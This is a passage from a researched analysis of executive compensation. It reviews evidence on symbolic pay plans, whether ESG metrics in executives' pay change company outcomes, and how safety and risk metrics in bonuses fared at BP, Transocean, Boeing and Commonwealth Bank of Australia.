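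Delay is the easiest of these to check. Westphal and Zajac searched their data, which ended in 1992, for companies that made their first grant some time after adopting a plan, and found none. They add that a company intending to use a plan has no obvious reason to wait. The check is thorough for a plan adopted in 1985 but covers only about a year for one adopted in 1991.

The argument that boards adopt some plans only for show therefore depends on the pattern across many companies. Plans went unused more often under powerful chief executives and among late adopters, which is hard to explain by bad luck or caution alone. At any single company, the lack of a grant is a reason to ask the board what happened.

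These studies measure whether companies used their plans, not whether anyone's routines changed. A grant gives the chief executive something to gain from better results, but the goals may be easy to meet, and even a demanding goal may not change decisions inside the company. Work may therefore have gone on as before at many of the 95 companies with substantive plans. The buyback research comes closer to measuring action, because a company that buys back shares has done what it announced. But as Westphal and Zajac acknowledge, buybacks don't directly involve a company's core work.

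The 52% is also a poor estimate for today. It covers chief executives of large US companies more than 30 years ago, and it counts only plans that made no awards at all, which are unusually easy to identify. It would not include a company that makes awards every year but gives a new metric, such as an environmental target, too little weight to matter.

### What investors could see, then and now

A company normally announced a new plan and its first grants in the same proxy statement, so an investor who read the whole document in 1987 could see if no grant had been made yet. In Westphal and Zajac's view, the investor probably didn't know that companies often left such plans unused, or that a plan with no grant at the start would never have one. Buying the shares on news of the plan could therefore have been a reasonable bet that grants would follow.

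This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises a later study of 860 buyback plans announced between 1980 and 1994, in which Zajac and Westphal found that investors' reactions turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s. The reactions then grew more favourable even as companies carried out fewer of their plans. The researchers attribute this to a shared belief that buybacks are good for shareholders, which persisted despite evidence of what companies did. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* suggests how such a belief might survive. Stock analysts may privately doubt buybacks but underestimate how many of their colleagues do too, so each goes along with what looks like the general opinion.

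Unused pay plans are now easier to spot. In 1992, just after the period Westphal and Zajac studied, the SEC began to require standard tables of executive pay. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC began to require a fuller written explanation in 2006, and after the financial crisis Congress required a comparison of pay with performance. One of the current tables lists the awards a company has granted under its plans, so a reader can check in a few minutes whether a plan has been used. Westphal and Zajac had to go through old proxy statements to find this out for their 1998 study.

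Two SEC proposals from 2026 would change this again, though neither is final. The May proposal would lighten the rules for the roughly 80% of public companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion. EIN Presswire's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* reports that these companies could drop the table of awards and the written explanation, and stop holding advisory shareholder votes on pay. The November proposal might make unused plans more visible for the two executives it would still cover. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* describes separate tables for pay granted and pay earned, and a third that would track each share award from grant to vesting, exercise or expiry.

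## Does tying executives' pay to environmental and social goals change what firms do?

Most recent research on new pay metrics concerns ESG metrics, which tie part of executives' pay to environmental, social or governance results, such as carbon emissions, injuries or the share of women in senior jobs. Thousands of companies have added them since 2011. Researchers have not shown that these metrics, on average, improve a company's overall environmental and social record. Narrow, numerical targets seem to work better, at least for the outcomes they measure.

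### The spread of ESG metrics and the American retreat

*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) examines about 10,000 listed companies worldwide. The share that tied executives' pay to at least one ESG metric rose from 1% in 2011 to 12% in 2018 and 38% in 2021.

Europe has since gone much further than North America. Ghisolfi (2026), in *E&S Metrics in Executive Remuneration*, gives figures from ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how investors should vote at shareholder meetings). In September 2025, 80% of European companies included environmental or social metrics in executives' variable pay, compared with 38% in North America. The US share fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020, while the Canadian share kept rising. The share also varies within Europe. ISS's *The Nordic Shift* reports 78% for Denmark and 47% for Sweden.

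The gap is much smaller among the largest companies. According to *Human capital remains key feature in executive incentive plans despite ESG reframing* (2026), by the pay consultancy WTW, 76% of S&P 500 companies reported at least one ESG metric in their 2025 filings, compared with 80% of large companies across 18 markets. The S&P 500 figure had barely fallen in a year, but the share with a diversity metric dropped from 55% to 34%. WTW attributes the drop in diversity metrics to court rulings and executive orders.

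Boards are also replacing general ESG scorecards with more specific goals. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, a 2026 report for the business research group The Conference Board, compared US filings from 2023 to 2025. In annual bonuses, broad ESG, environmental and workforce metrics became less common, while governance metrics, social metrics and board discretion became more common. The cuts continued in 2026. When 80 of the S&P 100 had published that year's proxy statements, sustainability was the category they had removed most often, according to proxypro, in *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*

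Before diversity metrics receded, the share of S&P 500 companies linking pay to diversity grew by 44% between 2021 and 2023, according to the Conference Board's *Emerging Trends in C-Suite Pay*. A metric that comes and goes with the political climate fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations adopt what outsiders expect of them. However, a board that fears a lawsuit has a practical reason to drop a diversity metric, even one that was working.

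### Evidence that the metrics work

The best-known favourable study is Flammer, Hong and Minor's *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria* (2019). According to Riverbend Advisors, they built a database of S&P 500 companies that tied executives' pay to social and environmental criteria between 2004 and 2013. They concluded that adopting such criteria made companies focus more on the long term, raised their market value and improved their impact on society and the environment.

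Few companies had such criteria at the time, so these results may not apply to the many companies that added them around 2021. Later adopters may care more about appearances, as Westphal and Zajac found with long-term incentive plans.

Cohen and colleagues studied a larger, more recent sample of 4,395 companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. They compared each company with itself over time to see whether its direct carbon emissions changed differently when executives' pay included an ESG metric. They also adjusted for the year and for the company's size, profitability and debt.

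Tying executives' pay to a carbon metric reduced emissions by a statistically significant amount, while tying it to an ESG metric of any kind had no detectable effect. The estimated reduction was about eleven times as large for carbon metrics (a coefficient of −0.77, against −0.07 for ESG metrics in general).

The researchers also looked at ESG ratings, in which commercial agencies score a company's record. Ratings from two of three agencies rose after companies adopted ESG pay. The increase at one of those two, Sustainalytics, was about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale and only marginally significant. For companies with carbon metrics, ratings rose at KLD, fell at Sustainalytics and didn't change at Refinitiv.

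Companies didn't become more profitable after adopting ESG pay, and their annual share returns were about 3 percentage points lower, although that result is marginal too. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the idea that ESG pay is window dressing, but they acknowledge that their results on emissions, ratings and financial performance are "not statistically strong".

### Choosing metrics the company already does well on

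Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that boards should add metrics where executives are neglecting something important. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2026), in *Beyond ESG*, tested whether boards do this, using data on 10,636 companies in 34 countries from 2011 to 2021. They measured performance by the tone of news and reports from outside sources, such as regulators and campaign groups, and left out what companies wrote about themselves.

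Companies were more likely to add ESG metrics after bad news about their overall record, but they tended to choose topics where their news had been good. For example, a chemical plant with leaking pipes and an excellent injury record might add a metric for injuries. In an average year, a company had a 0.6% chance of adopting any particular metric, such as one for water use. When news on that topic was one standard deviation better, the chance rose to about 1%. A serious incident made a company slightly less likely to adopt a metric on the topic concerned.

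Gantchev and colleagues think boards add metrics largely to win over shareholders. In many countries shareholders vote on executives' pay ("say on pay"), though in some the vote is only advisory. Companies tended to add metrics, both financial and ESG, after many shareholders voted against the pay plan. Each extra metric was then associated with 0.2 percentage points more shareholder support, and companies with more metrics also faced fewer shareholder proposals.

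That comparison can't show that the metrics won the votes, because companies on good terms with their shareholders may also explain their pay more fully. The researchers therefore used the list of up to 24 peers, of similar size and in the same industry, that ISS selects to judge each company's pay. The last few companies to make the list closely resemble the first few to miss it, but only those on the list affect ISS's advice. A company was 13.7 percentage points more likely to adopt a particular ESG metric if all the peers that just made its list used it, and 11.0 points more likely if all the companies that just missed the list did. The researchers attribute the difference to ISS's selection.

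Gantchev and colleagues then estimated what happened when companies added metrics because their ISS peers had them. Each extra metric raised say-on-pay support by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points. An ESG metric also improved news on that topic the following year by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. But companies with more ESG metrics did not have a better ESG record overall. They suggest that the metrics may divert attention towards goals that are easier to reach. If so, this is means–ends decoupling, because executives respond to the metric but the company's overall record does not improve.

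In *Beyond ESG*, a set of comments on an earlier version of the study, the economist Dirk Jenter doubts that the peer method isolates cause and effect. He suspects that ISS groups companies that are alike in ways the researchers can't observe. The study's current version answers part of this objection by controlling for the companies that just missed the list. But those companies predict adoption almost as well as the ISS peers do, so similarity between companies probably explains much of the copying.

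Jenter also doubts that a metric needs a large bonus attached to affect behaviour. If a board publishes a target that everyone can check, the chief executive probably doesn't want to miss it, however small the bonus.

### How much pay depends on ESG results

*Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Matthias Efing and three colleagues, summarises their study of 674 executives at 73 large European companies from 2013 to 2020. Their unusually detailed pay data include both the weights boards set in advance and the amounts they paid. By 2020, 60% of the executives had an ESG metric in their annual bonus, but ESG metrics made up less than 5% of performance-linked pay on average. At that average, an executive with $2 million of performance-linked pay would have less than $100,000 tied to ESG metrics.

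A metric is binding if the board fixes its weight at the start of the year, and discretionary if the board can decide at the end how much it counts. Binding ESG metrics accounted for 1% of the variation in annual bonuses, while other binding metrics, mostly financial, accounted for 87%. Energy companies and utilities tended to use binding ESG metrics with relatively large weights, while financial companies often had a long list of discretionary ones.

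ESG goals may carry less weight in American bonus plans than they appear to. Hodgson and Jones found that annual plans with both financial and non-financial metrics typically give the non-financial ones 25% to 30% of the weight. But the non-financial metrics include customer service, project milestones and personal goals as well as ESG. Long-term plans, which are often worth more, rarely include ESG metrics.

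Executives also seem to meet ESG targets easily. Efing and colleagues found that pay varied less from year to year for executives whose pay depended more on ESG results, which may mean that the ESG targets were less ambitious than the financial ones. At Airbnb, executives scored 100% in every category of their bonus in 2025, according to proxypro. The company's annual bonus plan for 2026 uses only revenue growth and profit margins.

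Executives' results on the ESG metrics in their contracts make little difference to their total pay. Gantchev and colleagues found that chief executives earned 5.6% more when their company's overall ESG news was one standard deviation better, whether or not their contracts mentioned ESG. An equal improvement on the metrics in the contract added only 1.6%. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, companies with ESG pay gave executives about 0.05% more in salary and cash bonus for each 1% cut in emissions. For an executive earning $2 million in salary and bonus, a 10% cut in emissions would be worth about $10,000.

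Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) go further in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, they argue that executives with power over their boards can use ESG metrics to disguise excessive pay, because outsiders find it hard to measure and verify ESG results. This argument applies the political explanation of empty pay plans to ESG metrics.

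ESG metrics don't seem to make executives richer on average. Cohen and colleagues found no link between the metrics and unusually high pay, and neither did Gantchev and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues also found that companies with more independent directors were more likely to use the metrics. The complaint that the goals are vague is better supported than the complaint that they inflate pay.

### What happened to emissions

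Ratings and news coverage can improve while a company pollutes as much as before. In *Rewarding Green Goals*, Loaiza and Probst (2026) instead tracked the tonnes of direct greenhouse gas emissions that companies report to CDP, which surveys them on climate matters. The study followed 512 companies in 23 countries from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 56% made their chief executive eligible for an environmental bonus at some point in that period.

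In the simplest comparison with similar companies that had no such bonus, the adopters' emissions fell by a statistically significant 7% to 8%. However, this method can mislead when companies adopt bonuses in different years. It partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose emissions may still be changing because of their own bonuses. Loaiza and Probst therefore prefer a newer method that avoids such comparisons. It estimates a larger fall, about 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 6%, so the result is not statistically significant.

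They also ran two tests on companies that had probably adopted the bonus because of outside influence. One used the spread of environmental bonuses among other companies in the same country, and the other used a European Union disclosure law that affects American companies with European subsidiaries. Neither found a significant effect, but the estimate from the disclosure law is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any result.

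Loaiza and Probst conclude that these bonuses, as companies now design them, are more symbolic than effective. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that the bonuses haven't been shown to cut emissions, since the figures don't rule out a substantial cut. On average, companies adopted the bonus in 2021, leaving about three years for any effect to appear. Replacing a furnace or a power plant may take longer.

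The design of the bonuses is a better reason for doubt. In a sample of 50 American companies that had the bonus in 2023, the environmental part was tiny compared with salary, other bonuses and share awards. Across the wider group, most of the metrics that companies described as related to emissions were qualitative, such as progress on a sustainability strategy, rather than numerical targets. Most of the American bonuses also depended on a single year's results, which gives an executive little reason to begin a five-year project.

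### Weaker incentives to raise the share price

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that even a small ESG metric can matter if the board weakens other incentives to make room for it. In *ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation*, Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025) looked for such weakening in the share and option awards of 5,671 executives at 735 US companies from 2008 to 2023.

For each financial metric in an award, such as earnings per share, they estimated how much more the executive could expect to receive from that metric alone if the share price rose by 1%. The average was $23,560. After a company added at least one ESG metric, the figure fell by about $4,600, or 20%. It rose by a similar amount if the company later removed its ESG metrics. In *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives*, Gómez illustrates the change with rounded numbers: a 5% rise in the share price that used to bring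 an executive $100,000 now brings $80,000.

The reduction was larger, at about $8,400, for executives with four or more ESG metrics. Each additional ESG metric without a clear benchmark and payout cut the figure by $1,769, while adding a clearly defined ESG metric or another financial metric had no detectable effect.

In *How ESG Pay Metrics Change CEO Incentives*, Agarwal and colleagues regard this as sensible contract design. They found that total pay didn't change and that companies didn't give executives more time-vested equity in compensation. They use these results to reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita and to the economist Alex Edmans, who would rather pay chief executives in long-term shares than set them ESG targets.

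But there is only slight evidence that executives turned their attention to ESG goals. A share-price incentive one standard deviation lower was associated with an ESG rating 0.93 points higher, when the average rating was 60.3 out of 100. The political explanation could also account for the result. A chief executive who dislikes risk would welcome the same total pay with less of it tied to the share price, especially if the ESG targets were easy to meet.

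### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as success. Cohen and colleagues give the example of Schneider Electric, a French company that in 2020 based a quarter of its chief executive's long-term plan on four outside ratings and indices. For one of these, a climate score from CDP, the chief executive received nothing for a C, half the amount for a B and the full amount for an A. Under a plan like this, a chief executive could meet the target by raising the company's ratings without the company polluting any less. Loaiza and Probst point out that most earlier research used ratings, which partly reflect how much a company discloses and how it organises its oversight.

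Companies also choose whether to adopt ESG pay, and their reasons can bias the results in either direction. Cohen and colleagues found that ESG pay was more common at companies that had already pledged to cut emissions. If those companies would have made the cuts anyway, the bonus will look more effective than it is. But Gantchev and colleagues found some signs that a company's ESG record worsened after it added metrics. This may be because boards add metrics when they expect trouble, which could hide a real benefit.

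The three large international studies also mainly record whether a company has a metric, not how much money depends on it or whether the board can override it. A binding target in tonnes worth 20% of the bonus counts the same as a 2% allowance for "progress on sustainability". If only the first kind works and most companies have the second, the average effect will be close to zero.

Differences in how specific the goals are could reconcile several of the findings. Cohen and colleagues found an effect on emissions for carbon metrics but not for ESG metrics in general. Gantchev and colleagues found improvement only on the topic a metric covered. Loaiza and Probst combined vague and numerical environmental goals in their estimates and found no clear effect. They also note that early contracts, of the kind Flammer and colleagues studied, more often had concrete targets. According to Loaiza and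 Probst, that study found more green innovation and less pollution other than greenhouse gases.

None of these researchers could assign bonuses to companies at random, which would be the surest way to measure their effect. The newer of Loaiza and Probst's two comparisons between adopters and similar companies has the strongest design for testing whether bonuses affect pollution. It measures emissions in tonnes, allows for different adoption dates, and shows no sign that the two groups' emissions were diverging before the bonus. It still can't rule out that adopters changed their environmental plans at the same time for other reasons.

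The ISS peer method handles that problem better in principle, because a company doesn't control which others narrowly make its peer list. But a company may copy its peers' environmental practices along with their pay metrics, and the outcome in that study is the tone of news coverage. A more decisive test would follow emissions at companies that give binding, numerical carbon targets substantial weight in executive pay. It would probably need a much larger sample than 512 companies, since so few set such targets.

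## What happened when safety and risk control were written into bonuses?

Oil companies, builders, aircraft makers and banks tied bonuses to safety or risk control before most companies tied them to ESG results. Many of their metrics are narrow and numerical, the kind that seems to work best. Their failures have also led to official inquiries, which can obtain documents and interviews that academic researchers rarely get. In several of these cases, the company measured performance and paid bonuses on the result, but the metric didn't cover the danger that mattered, or the people who supplied the figures gained from a good score.

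### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common accidents, such as slips, falls and cuts. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in the plant. Companies usually measure personal safety by the total recordable incident rate. This is the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees.

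A plant's injury rate can fall while the plant becomes more dangerous. Suppose 10 employees at a refinery are hurt each year, and the refinery has a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion each year. Managers then install better handrails, which cuts injuries to 7, but let pipes corrode until the chance of an explosion is 1 in 20. The injury rate has fallen by 30%, but an explosion is five times as likely. In 19 years out of 20 there would be no explosion, so the injury figures would not reflect the added risk.

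BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of the company's US refineries. It concluded that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates but had "mistakenly interpreted" them as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*).

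The refinery reinforced the mistake by tying workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bonus gave workers no financial reason to report a hazard such as a corroded pipe. The Baker Panel also found that workers feared reprisals if they reported potentially risky conditions. None of this proves that the bonus contributed to the explosion. The panel mainly criticised BP's leadership, which had not established process safety as a core value across the refineries, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007).

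A refinery needs to track warning signs that appear before an accident, such as small leaks, overdue inspections and failed tests of relief valves. Counting explosions instead of injuries wouldn't have solved the problem. The Baker Panel warned that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and may make people complacent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP's senior executives use new indicators of safety performance and improve incident reporting, and that BP add a director with expertise in process safety.

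### Transocean's bonus for the year of the Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while working on BP's Macondo well. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The following year, the company told shareholders that by its own measures it had achieved "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The SEC asked Transocean to justify the statement, and in its reply the company proposed a much fuller account of its bonuses (Transocean, 2011).

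That account, from Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (an amended annual report), shows how the bonus worked. Safety had a weight of 25%, split equally between the recordable incident rate and a "total potential severity rate", which gave each incident points according to how badly it could have hurt someone. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points each metric added to the bonus, with 100 as the target.

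| Metric | Weight | Result in 2010 | Payout | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 12.5% | 0.74, against a target of 0.73 | 95.2% by formula, cut to 0% | 0 |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 35.4, against a target of 38.0 | 134.8% | 16.8 |
| Cash flow measure | 50% | $226 million, with no payout below $750 million | 0% | 0 |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $792.6 million, with no payout from $747 million up | 0% | 0 |
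| New business software | 15% | Introduced early, with staff trained and the system running | 187% | 28.0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 44.8 |

(The filing gives 173% for the software, but this doesn't produce the reported total. The filing's own scales give 187%, which does.)

Under the bonus formula, the two safety measures together would have paid 115% of target. The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the incident rate because of the deaths, and the board's compensation committee agreed. This cut the safety payout to 67.4% of target and the whole bonus from about 57% to 44.8%. The executives still earned more from the software than from safety, and they earned nothing from the financial metrics.

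The safety score could be above target in such a year because deaths had little weight in it. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means roughly 150 recordable cases. The nine deaths were at most nine of those cases, and each counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The severity measure was meant to correct for this, but its scale ran from 1 point for minor first aid to only 30 for a death. Even if Transocean scored each death separately, the nine deaths made up 270 of the year's 7,133 points, or less than 4%. The published scale had no higher value for an incident that could sink a rig or release oil for months.

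The company's boast was accurate in one sense. It recorded nine employee deaths in 2010, all on the Deepwater Horizon, and its incident rate was the lowest in three years. Its severity rate was higher than the 34.0 published for 2008, but Transocean had since stopped allowing for mitigating factors. Without that allowance, the 2008 figure would have been 43.5. The company's personal safety had improved in a year when its process safety failed catastrophically, the same combination the Baker Panel had described at BP three years earlier.

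The manager responsible for the rig or site filled in the incident report and entered the data that produced its severity value, subject to company review. For a dropped tool, the manager recorded its weight and the height of the fall. These measurements are less open to judgement than a general rating, but the first figures still came from someone whose own record was at stake.

The committee's use of discretion was uneven. In 2008, when two employees died, it paid nothing for safety, and executives received an average of 87.4% of their target bonuses. In 2009, four employees died in separate regions within a short time, and the committee cancelled the entire bonus. In 2010, nine died, and the executives kept part of the safety bonus. The SEC asked why, and the amended filing explains what the committee did each year but gives no rule connecting the decisions.

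The override also cost executives little compared with the rest of their pay. Without it, the incident rate would have added 11.9 points to the bonus, worth about $100,000 to Newman. His target pay for the year was $7.2 million, including $5.4 million in long-term awards, and a safety score exactly on target would have earned him about 3% of that total. The chief financial officer, Ricardo Rosa, lost about $40,000 through the override. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, the committee gave Rosa a retention award of time-vested share units with a target value of $800,000, citing competition for executives and the need for stability.

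Executives probably lost more through their shares. Transocean granted them options in February 2010 at an exercise price of $83.32, and by October the average share price was $63.75. Share units granted in 2008 paid nothing because the company's return over three years was too far below its competitors'. This supports the view that executives can lose money after a disaster through long-term share awards, even without a safety metric, at least if the disaster is expensive for shareholders. But executives already had those incentives before the explosion, and the incentives didn't prevent it.

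In April 2011 the company apologised that some of its wording "may have been insensitive" (National Wildlife Federation, 2011), but it did not apologise for the bonuses. It kept the weight of safety at 25% for 2011.

### Do injury bonuses suppress reports?

BP and Transocean assumed that their injury counts were accurate. But if a crew gets a bonus for a month without injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the whole crew money. Many safety experts therefore believe that these bonuses reduce reports rather than injuries. This is plausible, and there are documented cases, but the measured effects are less consistent than the experts' warnings suggest.

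GAO distinguished rate-based programmes, which reward low injury counts, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. It found 26 relevant studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011. Six assessed incentive programmes, and only two of those measured injury reporting. Neither found an effect on reporting, and only one, a survey of nurses, concerned rate-based rewards. Both relied on workers' beliefs about reporting, which may differ from actual reporting. Researchers need medical records to identify people who were hurt but didn't report it, and they seldom have access to them.

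The evidence in GAO's review that rewarding low injury rates suppresses reporting therefore came mainly from interviews with more than 50 experts and officials. Several of them expected the most under-reporting where injuries were easy to hide, the reward was large and a whole team lost its prize if one person reported an injury. GAO also surveyed American manufacturers and estimated that 22% had programmes rewarding low injury rates in 2010, rising to 45% among those with at least 250 workers. The programmes were more common where customers asked for injury rates before signing a contract (38%, against 13% where they didn't ask). Managers whose customers ask for these rates have a reason to want a low count even without a bonus.

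A later survey found the opposite of what the experts feared about rewards. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,020 apprentices in and around Chicago and St. Louis how often workers at their current site reported injuries and which safety programmes their employer used. The table compares sites with and without each programme. A ratio of 1 means regular reporting was equally common at both, and 0.5 means it was half as common at sites with the programme.

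| Programme at the site | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 1.23 | 1.04 to 1.46 |
| Rewards for crews with few injuries | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| Rewards for supervisors with few injuries | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for injured workers | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.78 |

These results don't show that prizes encourage reporting, because sites with prizes were also more likely to coach workers on safety and may have had better-organised employers. Only 59 apprentices worked where supervisors received rewards, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The result for discipline is much clearer. Under a third of the apprentices said that workers at their site rarely or never reported injuries, and many of their comments were about losing their jobs. One wrote of incentive programmes: "Don't report it and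 we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Another thought prizes were the only thing that made people more careful.

One way to detect under-reporting is to compare minor injuries with serious ones, which are harder to hide. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study that made this comparison on farms whose insurance premiums included an incentive. Injury claims fell overall, but claims for injuries that kept someone off work for 30 days or more did not. If the farms had become generally safer, serious injuries should have fallen too. The pattern is consistent with farmers not claiming for minor injuries, but safety measures that prevented only minor injuries would produce the same result.

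*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, a case study, concluded that corporate and plant-level incentives indirectly but significantly discouraged workers from reporting. Managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries and misunderstood which injuries they had to record. Someone else's bonus can also discourage an injured worker from reporting. A carpenter quoted in the blog post *Research injury under-reporting* (2015) knew a colleague who broke his wrist at work but said it had happened at home so that the foreman would keep his bonus.

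The best-documented case involves fraud by a manager, not workers failing to report injuries. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, paid a contractor, the Shaw Group, safety bonuses for its work at three nuclear sites. The contract made the Shaw Group responsible for counting the injuries that determined its bonus. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced 78 Months Prison*, the contractor's safety manager generated false injury rates, which the company used to collect more than $2.5 million. The TVA Office of the Inspector General (2024) reports that the false figures covered 2004 to 2006 and that the jury heard evidence of more than 80 injuries. Its investigation took six years.

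These problems make favourable results on executives' bonuses hard to interpret. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper, found fewer injuries at companies that tied executives' pay to workplace safety, and more injuries where bonuses were more sensitive to performance in general. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the higher injury numbers if strong rewards for output draw attention away from safety. The lower numbers could mean that executives made work safer or that employees reported fewer of their injuries. A researcher could check by looking at deaths and long absences, as the farm study did.

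The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has acted on the risk without waiting for better evidence. In June 2011 it prohibited rate-based rewards at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety records from routine inspections. One regional office told GAO that almost 20% of its participants weren't complying. A wider OSHA rule took effect at the end of 2016. It prohibited employers from discouraging workers from reporting injuries and was aimed partly at incentive programmes, as SHRM's *Viewpoint* explains.

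### Boeing before and after the door plug

An aircraft maker has a similar problem, because its injury rate doesn't count passengers, the people most at risk. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later added product safety and quality to its annual bonus plan. By 2023, financial results determined 75% of the bonus, and operational goals, including safety, quality, climate and diversity, determined the other 25%.

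On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to give access for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so nobody inspected the reinstallation. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the procedure for removing parts. In terms of routine dynamics, the company had a written procedure that its workers didn't consistently perform.

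Boeing changed the bonus again in March 2024. In the commercial aircraft division, safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus. In the defence and services divisions, financial results would still determine 75%, and the other 25% would depend only on safety and quality. The change in the commercial division is unusually large, and it follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice in one respect, because Boeing cut the reward for financial results and raised the reward for safety.

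The best evidence about daily practice at Boeing comes from an expert panel that Congress required after the crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration appointed. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written safety management system followed international standards, but the procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused staff. Some employees doubted that they could report concerns without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, to protect them from pressure, but managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and furlough rankings.

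The panel did most of its work while the 25% plan was in force, so we can't tell from its report whether the 60% plan has done better. The report does show that a company can reward safety at the top while an engineer further down still fears that raising a problem will hurt his salary. For that engineer, the annual raise may be a stronger incentive than the company bonus.

### Australian banks and the missing penalty

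In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, over more than 50,000 alleged breaches of anti-money-laundering law. Most were late reports of large cash deposits at its machines. The bank's board cancelled that year's short-term bonuses for the chief executive and other top executives, and the bank later paid a A$700 million penalty.

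The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, appointed a panel of three to find out how this had happened. In its May 2018 report, the panel argued that years of financial success had made the bank less alert to other risks. It also concluded that until the lawsuit, the pay system had "little sting" for senior managers when risk or customer outcomes were poor. The bank already had the power to reduce their bonuses, but the board hardly used it, so it had little effect. APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed the problems, a penalty that didn't depend on the bank's own pay committee.

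The month before, APRA had published a wider review of pay at 12 large financial institutions. It examined how boards had decided executives' pay in practice, as well as the written policies. The policies met APRA's minimum requirements, but the practice often fell short of APRA's aim that pay should encourage sound risk management. The fault here was mainly in how performance was scored, whereas at Wells Fargo the sales targets for ordinary staff were themselves part of the problem.

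The standard that followed, CPS 511, applied to the largest banks from January 2023 and to other institutions over the following year. For large institutions it has four main requirements:

- Boards must give non-financial measures "material weight" in variable pay. APRA had first proposed limiting financial measures to half, but dropped the limit after consultation.
- Boards must be able to reduce variable pay, if necessary to zero, when risk management or conduct has been poor.
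- A chief executive must wait up to six years for at least 60% of variable pay, which leaves time for hidden failures to appear.
- The institution must be able to claw back pay for at least two years after the executive receives it.

Deferral addresses a weakness in Transocean's plan, where the safety bonus depended on a single year. A bank loan or a neglected control may take several years to cause visible harm, and it is much easier to withhold pay than to recover it after the executive has spent it. The long deferral also makes the standard hard to evaluate. The first awards with a six-year deferral won't vest in full until about 2029, so most of the pay that boards could reduce under the new rules hasn't been paid yet.

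### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the company paid for | Who scored it | What happened to pay after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transocean | Injury rate and potential severity | Site managers reported incidents, and a board committee could override the result | The committee cancelled half of the safety part and paid 44.8% of the target bonus |
| Shaw Group | Injury rate | The contractor's own safety manager supplied the figures | The company repaid the bonuses and more under a civil agreement |
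| Boeing | Financial results, with safety and quality among the other goals | Managers and the board | The chief executive declined his 2023 bonus but still received about $33 million, mostly in shares |
| Commonwealth Bank | Mainly financial and other business goals, with a power to adjust for risk | Senior managers and the board | The board cancelled top executives' short-term bonuses after the lawsuit |

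The metric itself didn't reduce pay after the failure in any of these cases. A committee, a prosecutor or the executive concerned had to intervene. A formula can't anticipate every disaster, so a board needs the power to override it. But Transocean's committee and the Australian banks show that this power is unpredictable when directors use it without a stated rule. An executive deciding whether to stop a job for safety would have had little idea how much pay a disaster might cost him.

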